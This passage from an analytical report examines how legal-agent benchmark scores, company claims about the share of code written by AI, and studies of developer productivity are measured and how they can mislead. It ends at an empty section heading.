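Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, released a very different test in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Each task comes with a folder of documents and an instruction, averaging about 50 words, like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer. The model works as an agent, which means it searches the folder, picks out the relevant material and writes the finished document.

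One task concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent must find every contract clause that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight important contracts among other papers that may be irrelevant. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the folder and wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering facts, dollar amounts, severity ratings and recommended actions. The benchmark has about 75,000 such criteria in total, and the agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion for that task.

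*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came first on a private set of similar tasks, passing 7.1% of them. GPT-5.5, which earned the A grades at Maryland, passed 2.1%.

Outside firms have since run newer models. The testing company Artificial Analysis published its first results in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and a later version in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Vals AI, another tester, reported its results in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Both firms used 120 private tasks.

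| Test | Leading model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

The rows do not form a clean trend, because the testers used different scaffolds, graders and versions of the tasks. A score of 27% on 120 tasks also has a margin of error of about 8 points each way, so Gemini 4 Argon's two-point lead over the next model in its table could easily be due to chance.

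### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a number

The gap between the last two columns is mostly arithmetic. If a task has n criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability c, the chance that it meets them all is

P(pass) = cⁿ

Harvey's tasks average about 60 criteria. A model that meets 96% of them would meet every criterion, and therefore pass, on about 9% of tasks (0.96⁶⁰), so the same work can be reported as 96% or 9%. At 98% it would pass 30% of tasks, and it would need nearly 99% to pass half.

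The formula assumes that failures are independent, so it predicts a pass rate of about 10% from Gemini 4 Argon's 96.3%. The actual pass rate was 27%, probably because failures cluster. In the purchase task, each planted issue accounts for between four and nine criteria, so a model that overlooks one issue can fail all of its criteria, yet meet every criterion in another task. Differences in the number of criteria per task would also raise the pass rate above the formula's prediction.

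Reports don't always make clear which measure their figures use. In July, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 7.5% of tasks and met 91.1% of criteria. *Thomson*, a technical report from Thomson Reuters (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), lists the same model at 86.9% on "Harvey LAB", a score that must be based on some form of partial credit. A reader who saw only the 7.5% and the 86.9% might think one of the testers had made a mistake.

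Harvey's earlier benchmark, BigLaw Bench, gives partial credit on shorter tasks. Harvey (2026) reported 90.9% for Opus 4.7 on it, a month before the model scored 7.1% on the new test. The scoring rule explains only part of that drop, because Opus 4.7 had perfect scores on 45% of the BigLaw Bench tasks. The new tasks are also longer and give the model more chances to make mistakes.

Harvey defends the strict rule by arguing that a report which finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". This is persuasive if the missing item is a clause that could stop the deal. But the criteria also cover formatting, so a memo can fail for a misplaced heading as well as for a missed liability. The agent's memo is also a draft for a partner to review, and a partner can fix two small omissions in a few minutes. As a measure of how much a model would help that partner, all-or-nothing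 scoring can understate ability as badly as the February comparison group overstated GPT-4's.

The rule also magnifies faults in the test and errors in grading. Harvey later removed 17 criteria from the private set that no agent could have met. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks were impossible to pass. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of criteria at random would reject 45% of flawless submissions on tasks with 60 criteria.

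Some errors raise the score instead. A list of required points may not catch an invented fact elsewhere in the document, and Thomson Reuters (2026) warns that binary criteria can also miss a real citation that does not support the claim it is cited for. Artificial Analysis's newer version therefore gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any of the nine entries ranked above it, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%.

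Neither of Harvey's announcements gives a pass rate for human lawyers, so they don't show whether 7% or 27% is far below what a competent junior would score. Harvey also now has its own model on the benchmark it runs. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that the company, which OpenAI backs, has launched a model called Tenet. According to Harvey's *Post-Training Update*, Tenet passes 9 percentage points more of the benchmark's private tasks than the open model it started from, and ranks second overall.

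### Whether short tests still track progress

Exam grades and practical skill rose together between GPT-4 and the models of 2025, but among current models, scores on short legal questions seem to be a poor guide to longer work. Chen, Parker and colleagues ran five small models on LegalBench, a set of short legal reasoning tasks, and on Harvey's benchmark of longer tasks. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first on LegalBench with 83.1% and last on Harvey's benchmark with 34.2%, while Thomson Reuters' own model came last on LegalBench with 79.9% and first on Harvey's with 73.4%. Thomson Reuters had trained its model for legal work with tools, which partly explains the reversal, but a buyer who relied on LegalBench would still have ranked the two models the wrong way round for this kind of work.

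Harvey's benchmark also gives reason to doubt that legal ability levelled off in 2026. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, which uses the public tasks, GPT-5.4 scores 1.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 4.1%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scores 8.7%, Opus 4.8 scores 9.4% and Opus 5 scores 17.8%. Scores on the Maryland exams may already have been too high to show such gains. However, the scoring rule makes the gains look larger than they are. By the formula above, the score would double from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 if the share of criteria met rose only from 96.0% to 97.2%.

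## How the share of code written by AI is counted

Harvey published its harsh scoring rule, so readers can work out what a 7% pass rate means. Companies that announce how much of their code AI writes seldom say how they count it, and the industry has no standard rule. Two companies that use AI in the same way could honestly report 50% and 80%.

### Google's formula

Google did once give a definition. In June 2024 two of its engineers, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI was helping to complete 50% of the company's "code characters". The tool behind this was autocomplete. While an engineer typed, a language model proposed the next stretch of code, and the engineer could accept it with a single key. A footnote gives the calculation:

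share = A / (A + T)

A is the number of characters in the AI suggestions that engineers accepted, and T is the number of characters they typed. Google did not count pasted text.

The 50% therefore means that engineers accepted about as many characters as they typed. That isn't quite the same as AI writing half the code, because programmers also paste a lot, such as when they move a block between files or adapt an old solution. Suppose an engineer types 1,000 characters, accepts 1,000 and pastes 2,000. Google's formula gives an AI share of 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. If pasted text counts, the share is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%.

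Leaving out pastes can also leave AI-written code uncounted. If 500 of the pasted characters came from a chatbot, AI wrote 1,500 of the 4,000 characters, or 37.5%, but Google's formula still gives 50%.

The formula also counts characters when they enter the editor. As worded, it counts an accepted suggestion in full even if the engineer deletes it a minute later. It also counts typing that the engineer later deletes, so counting deleted text could raise or lower the AI share.

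Chandra and Tabachnyk's post also reports that engineers accepted 37% of suggestions, counting only those that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer wasn't typing. This acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of code written by AI, but it measures how often the tool's suggestions were good. A tool that made very few suggestions, all of them good, could have an acceptance rate near 100% and write almost none of the code.

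Four months later, Google's chief executive gave a much lower figure on an earnings call. Pichai (2024) said that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, because otherwise AI's share would have roughly halved in four months, and Pichai presented his figure as a sign of progress. He did not say what it covered.

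Pasted text could account for a gap of that size, as the invented example shows, but there is no evidence that it did. Google might also have switched from counting keystrokes in the editor to counting finished changes, or included code that engineers write outside the editor.

The later figures came without a definition too. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the share at "nearly half of all code" on the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). She presumably meant new code, since "all code" would include everything Google's engineers had written since the 1990s. Google announced its 75% figure in April 2026.

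| Date | Google's figure | Published definition |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% of code characters | Yes |
| October 2024 | More than 25% of new code | No |
| October 2025 | Nearly half of code | No |
| April 2026 | 75% of new code | No |

The apparent speed of the change depends on the starting date. The share grew by half in the 22 months from June 2024, but roughly tripled in the 18 months from October 2024. The last three figures may belong to one series, but Google published nothing with them to confirm this.

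There is also reason to think the 2024 formula had to change. It suits autocomplete, where a person and a model take turns within the same file. Google's April announcement describes engineers moving to agents, which can write whole files from an instruction in English. Under the old formula, an engineer who typed only instructions would score 100%, however many of the agent's files were discarded.

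### One month's code, counted five ways

Most companies that explain their figures refer to merged code, meaning code that has passed review and entered the shared codebase. This leaves out discarded suggestions, but companies must still make several decisions about what to count.

An imaginary team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month, 6,000 written by AI and 4,000 by people, who had substantial help from AI with 2,000 of theirs. A conventional code generator, a tool programmers have used for decades to produce repetitive files, adds another 2,000 merged lines. The team also runs 10,000 lines of throwaway scripts outside the shared codebase, 9,500 of them written by AI. A month later, 4,200 of the merged lines written by AI and 3,500 of those written by people are still in place.

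| What the team counts | AI's lines | Total lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines by AI or people | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| The same, plus the code generator's lines | 6,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines still there after a month | 4,200 | 7,700 | 55% |
| Merged lines plus throwaway scripts | 15,500 | 20,000 | 78% |
| Merged lines that AI wrote or greatly helped with | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |

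Each of these counts is defensible. Someone who has to maintain the code probably cares most about the lines that survive. Much of the research at an AI company consists of running experiments, so a count that excludes every script leaves out real work. But a newspaper reader who sees "80% of our code" will probably take it to mean the measure in the first row, and so overestimate that measure by 20 points.

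### Anthropic and the 90% forecast

Anthropic's figures show how much the reported share can depend on these choices. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

The forecast's outer deadline fell in September 2025. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traces what Amodei said about it from then on. In September he put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%", a wide range for checking a forecast of 90%. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many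 teams" but "not uniformly". News articles repeated his first answer, mostly without this qualification.

The share of code written by AI "on many teams" can be much higher than the average for the whole company. If a company has ten teams with equal output, and AI writes 90% of the code on four of them and 25% on the other six, then the 90% figure is true "on many teams", but the company's average is 51%.

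Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged lines across Anthropic and 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that ran once. Redwood Research based this on Amodei's statements, other public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It had no access to the codebase, so the 50% is an informed guess.

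Unlike Amodei, Redwood Research said what it was counting. It left out code that models produce during their own training, synthetic data and, probably, one-off code that nobody merges. It counted code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as employees sometimes write that kind of code.

The claims grew in January 2026, when Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, announced that he had written no code himself for over two months. He added that AI's share of the code across the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%". In the Fortune report *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) also quotes a company spokesperson, who put the company-wide share at between 70% and 90%. The share for Claude Code's own code was about 90%. Cherny was surely right about his own work, but as head of the team that builds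 Claude Code, he is not a typical user of it.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more careful figure, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. The company's leaders had been quoting "90% or more". According to a footnote, their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude.

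The footnote adds two reasons why the 80% may be too low. Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of the lines Claude wrote. It also leaves the output of conventional code generators among the lines not credited to Claude, though no person wrote those either. Anthropic doesn't say how large either effect is, but even modest ones would matter. For example, 80 of 100 merged lines might be credited to Claude. If Claude also wrote 5 of the other 20 and a generator produced another 5, then Claude wrote 85 of the 95 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 89%.

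Another of Anthropic's figures supports the correction. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had typed a fifth of that by hand, each would have been writing 1.6 times their entire daily output in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with employees' reports that they haven't written any code for months. The comparison is inexact because the eightfold increase describes a typical engineer and the one-fifth share describes the whole company, but people probably didn't type a good part of that fifth.

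Anthropic mentions only errors that make its figure too low. Attribution errors can also make it too high, for instance if the system credits Claude with a line that an engineer has since rewritten. Anthropic doesn't explain in the footnote how it treats such lines.

If Amodei's forecast meant merged code at Anthropic, and Redwood Research's estimate is roughly right, AI was writing about half of that code at the deadline, when he had expected 90%. In May, eight months after the deadline, Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80%", though the true share may have been near 90% by then. Redwood Research had guessed that the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true, and the May figure came at 14 months. If scripts count as well as merged code, Amodei was perhaps on time. The forecast was far off for the software industry in general.

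*When AI builds itself* also puts the share before Claude Code's launch in February 2025 in the low single digits, while Google had reported 50% eight months earlier. Engineers at a leading AI company are unlikely to have used AI only a tenth as much as Google's, so the gap probably arose because Google's formula counted every completed word and Anthropic's system missed most of what its staff got from AI. Anthropic describes employees in those years copying snippets from a chatbot into their editors, and a pasted snippet may carry no trace of where it came from.

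### Counts from outside the companies

An outside researcher could in principle count AI-written code by the same rule for everybody. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in the journal *Science* that examined Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of a program) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The study found that AI had written about 29% of the functions by programmers in the United States and a smaller share elsewhere.

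A finished function has no label showing who wrote it. Without the company's internal logs, a researcher has to infer the author from the code, usually with a classifier, a program trained to tell AI's code from people's. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. If s is AI's true share, d the proportion of AI's functions that the classifier catches, and f the proportion of human functions that it wrongly flags, then

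flagged share = s·d + (1 − s)·f

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 32% of all functions, the classifier would flag 29% of them. If it wrongly flagged 10% of human-written functions instead, the same 29% would mean that AI wrote only 27%. Researchers can measure the false alarms by running the classifier on code from before the tools existed, then correct for them. The share of AI-written functions that the classifier misses is harder to measure, because programmers edit the models' output and new models write differently from old ones.

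The *Science* figure gives a three-line function the same weight as a 300-line one. It covers one language and the code that people put on GitHub, whereas Google's and Anthropic's figures describe their own codebases. The code is also older than the article, because research takes time to publish. Anthropic's reported share rose from low single digits to over 80% in 15 months, and at that pace a year's delay would leave a finding out of date.

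Nolan's comparison also mixes figures from different dates. To show that AI's share was much lower outside the leading AI companies, Nolan cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had put it at about 30%. But Nadella gave that figure in April 2025, nine months before the Anthropic figures in the same article, so some of the gap is probably due to progress in between.

Surveys are quicker than studies of code, but they measure what people believe. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares several surveys. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed people who did. The 979 who answered the question about AI's share of their code estimated, on average, that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of what they committed or contributed in 2025. They expected the share to reach 55% in 2026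 and 65% in 2027.

This is the broad definition in the last row of the table above, so the share that AI wrote outright must be lower, unless the respondents misjudged the share. Everyone in the survey had also used AI at work in the previous year. If one programmer in ten had not used AI, and the rest matched Sonar's respondents, the average for all programmers would be about 38%.

An average across programmers also differs from a share of all code. Suppose one programmer writes 1,000 lines, 20% of them with AI, and another writes 9,000 lines, 80% of them with AI. Their average is 50%, but AI helped write 7,400 of the 10,000 lines, or 74%. Heavy users of AI may well produce more lines than others. If so, a survey average would understate AI's share of all code.

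EconoTimes also describes a survey that Hanover Research ran for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring other software. Hanover asked 200 American technology managers how much of their organisation's weekly code AI had generated or significantly refactored (restructured without changing what the code does), and 67% chose the range from 51% to 75%. The 67% is a share of managers, though it is easily misquoted as a share of code. The managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for software, and a manager has a less direct view of who wrote a line than the programmer does.

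In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. A developer who asks a chatbot one question a day counts toward that 51%, even if AI writes none of their code.

EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging such figures into an industry-wide share. Together, the figures roughly show that by 2025 AI was writing or shaping a substantial part of new code in places that had adopted it, but they aren't enough to determine whether the typical share was closer to a quarter or a half.

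### Use, difficulty and decisions

The share of code written by AI is decent evidence of adoption, as long as the company keeps its counting rule fixed. Anthropic's share rose too much for counting alone to explain it. Its engineers clearly moved most of their code-writing to Claude.

The share of code written by AI is poor evidence of how hard the work was, because a line that took a week of thought counts the same as a line of routine formatting. Anthropic gives an example of how this hides some of Claude's best work. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It finished in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days. A fix of that kind might change only one line of code.

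Counting lines can also overstate AI's contribution. Redwood Research points out that AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code with little effort, and that staff at an AI company may use their own tools as much as possible just to learn how the tools behave. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand and has AI add another 9,000 for web pages that display its results, AI writes 90% of the team's code but has taken over none of its old work.

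You also can't tell from the share who made the decisions. Amodei qualified his original forecast by saying that a programmer would still specify what the software should do and decide the overall design. An engineer may choose the design, reject two drafts and dictate the changes in a third without typing any of the final code, all of which then counts as written by AI.

Google's phrase "approved by engineers" also doesn't indicate how closely anyone looked. Cherny wrote that he had shipped 27 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in one day, all of them written by Claude. In a ten-hour day, that leaves about 22 minutes for each, including the time to decide what to ask for. That is plenty for a tiny change, and some of these may have been tiny, but the percentage of code counted as AI-written would be the same if they were large.

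As AI's share nears 100%, it also stops distinguishing between companies or years, much as a saturated benchmark stops distinguishing between models. Google seems to have reached that conclusion. In October 2026 the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked Pichai to update the old figure of 25%. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) recounts that Pichai called the number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. He pointed instead to rollbacks, changes engineers have to undo after release, which had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched Gemini 4 Argon.

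Rollbacks are closer to what a customer cares about, but this figure also needs a definition. Dominguez reports a fall in rollbacks, while a Chinese account of the same interview, *谷歌CEO最新访谈* by 龙, describes a fall in the rollback rate and adds that Google's internal code output rose by 30%. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third while output grew by 30%, the rate nearly halved. If the rate fell by a third, Google's engineers were undoing only about 13% fewer changes than before.

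## Whether more AI-written code means more software

AI could write 90% of a company's code without the company producing any more software. The volume of code is a better measure of output than the share written by AI. But Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

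The eightfold figure is an average across everyone who contributes code, so heavy users of AI can pull it up. Suppose ten engineers each used to merge the same amount of code. If nine of them now merge 4 times as much and the tenth merges 44 times as much, the average has risen eightfold, twice the increase for a typical engineer.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers have overestimated such gains before.

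### From lines of code to researcher output

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the uplift, U, that eight times as much code implies for the people producing it. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything twice as fast.

Kwa starts from a formula that economists often use for work with two ingredients, the Cobb-Douglas function:

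Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and writing up results. β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. Kwa assumes, pessimistically, that AI gives no help with anything except code. N then stays the same while C grows by a factor M, and the formula reduces to

U = M^β

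Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked thought reasonable. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83, well below 8 because half of the job has not sped up.

The result depends heavily on β, and Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took up a third of researchers' time, and about 4.3 if it took up 70%.

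The result depends much less on how well code and other work can substitute for each other, which economists measure with an elasticity, σ. At a low σ, extra code is nearly useless without more of the other work, as a left shoe is without a right one. At a high σ, a researcher can make up for less of one with more of the other. Cobb-Douglas assumes a σ of 1. Kwa tried other values in a more general formula, each time asking how fast coding must have become to produce eight times as much code:

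| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as fast | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times as fast | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, researchers have little use for extra code and move most of their time to other work. They could only have produced eight times as much code in so little time if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. In the bottom row, they have moved most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same volume. The two effects nearly cancel. The almost perfect cancellation at M = 8 is a mathematical coincidence, but the answer is fairly stable at nearby values too.

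Kwa's conclusion is more vulnerable on its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers worked on some tasks with AI and some without, and their finished changes were about 1.83 times as long when they could use it. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that gives an uplift of 2.1. The 95% interval for the factor is 1.22 to 2.57, which would put the uplift between 1.8 and 2.6. If AI also speeds up routine code more than difficult code, as seems likely, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 using the central factor of 1.83.

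He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain that rise, newer models would have to be far wordier than their predecessors, and he says they aren't.

People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another. People may also write more code than is useful because writing it has become fun. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably over 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate.

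Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. He argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, and Anthropic has published nothing that rules this out.

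Anthropic ran its staff poll in a quarter when code per person was 5.8 times the old level. Even without a correction for wordiness, the formula gives an uplift of 2.4 for that increase, whereas the median employee estimated 4. AI may have helped a good deal with work other than code, which Kwa's model leaves out, or the employees may have overestimated the uplift.

### Faster researchers and faster research

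Anthropic's own statements about the pace of its research give lower numbers. In April 2026 it put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a doubling. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on people. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

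Anthropic's statement covers only the part due to AI, so it excludes growth in computing. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of about 3.5.

METR has since examined the pace directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the same figure that Greenblatt's rule gives for Kwa's central uplift of 2.5.

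The agreement is weaker than it appears. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

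A threshold can also make a small difference sound large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

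### Trials with and without AI

Kwa has to infer how the same people would have done without AI, but an experiment can measure this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the METR trial that supplied the wordiness figure. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Most of the developers who used AI worked in Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

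Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. But the developers clearly overestimated how much AI helped them, which is a good reason to discount surveys such as Anthropic's.

The trial is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers today, because it tested models from the first half of 2025, before most developers worked with agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more,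 so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

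An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the remaining work falls from 70 hours to 65, and the measured saving is only 7%.

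Agents also made tasks hard to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

METR also used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. The staff appeared to finish those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on their true gain, since people turn to AI for the tasks it suits and do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. Staff members checked eight code changes in detail and counted three and a half as work that the person wouldn't have done without AI.

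A fourfold speedup on half of someone's day also produces less than a fourfold gain. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours and spends four in meetings, and puts the total gain at 2.5. That figure is the average of 4 and 1, which assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of meetings. Kwa's formula, which treats coding and meetings as only partly interchangeable, gives 2.

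### What happens to the extra code

Three large studies from 2026 track code further along the path to users. None is a randomised experiment, but all cover the period when the use of agents spread.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

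The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Each developer was therefore opening roughly 40 AI-written pull requests a month and 4 written by hand, compared with about 21 before, most of them written by hand. So AI replaced about 17 pull requests that people used to write and added about 23. The 90% share alone doesn't show this increase, because it would be the same if AI had only replaced pull requests that people used to write.

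To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. By this measure, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they started and more as their use grew, though people who were already becoming more productive may also have used AI more. Output also rose in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users. Better AI tools could have caused that shared rise, so He and colleagues put the true effect at a multiple of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

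He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and that new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. This is the opposite of what we would expect if developers had responded to the public target by padding their numbers, for example by splitting one change into three. Developers worked somewhat longer, but extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

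The strain appeared in code review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the code is as good as before, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and reverts don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

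A pull request is only a step towards a finished product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happened after that step in 718 firms, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering work. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%.

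To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted whole projects and the items that engineering teams close in their task-tracking software once the code is in use. Neither count rose significantly. The data are consistent with a true increase of up to 12%, so agents may have helped a little, but by well under 30%. The items might have become bigger, which would hide a gain, but they found no sign of that when they predicted how long each item would take an engineer.

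They attribute the shortfall to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic has also named human review as a new bottleneck. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided much of the delay by letting people review less. These firms may have been less willing to do that.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cover the longest stretch, from lines of code to the use of finished apps. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They chose earlier developers because many of today's apparent non-users probably use AI privately. These are the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents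 that work alone:

| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The headline gain of 180% is the rise in commits. Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%.

With an input of 17.3 and β at 0.5, Kwa's formula predicts an uplift of 4.2, more than three times the growth in releases. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a release today may contain more than it used to, and GitHub's developers include hobbyists whose work is unlike Anthropic's. But it suggests that the extra lines are worth much less than the old ones, as Rush suspected.

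Even the number of releases may overstate what users gained. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more of the apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

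### Why the results differ

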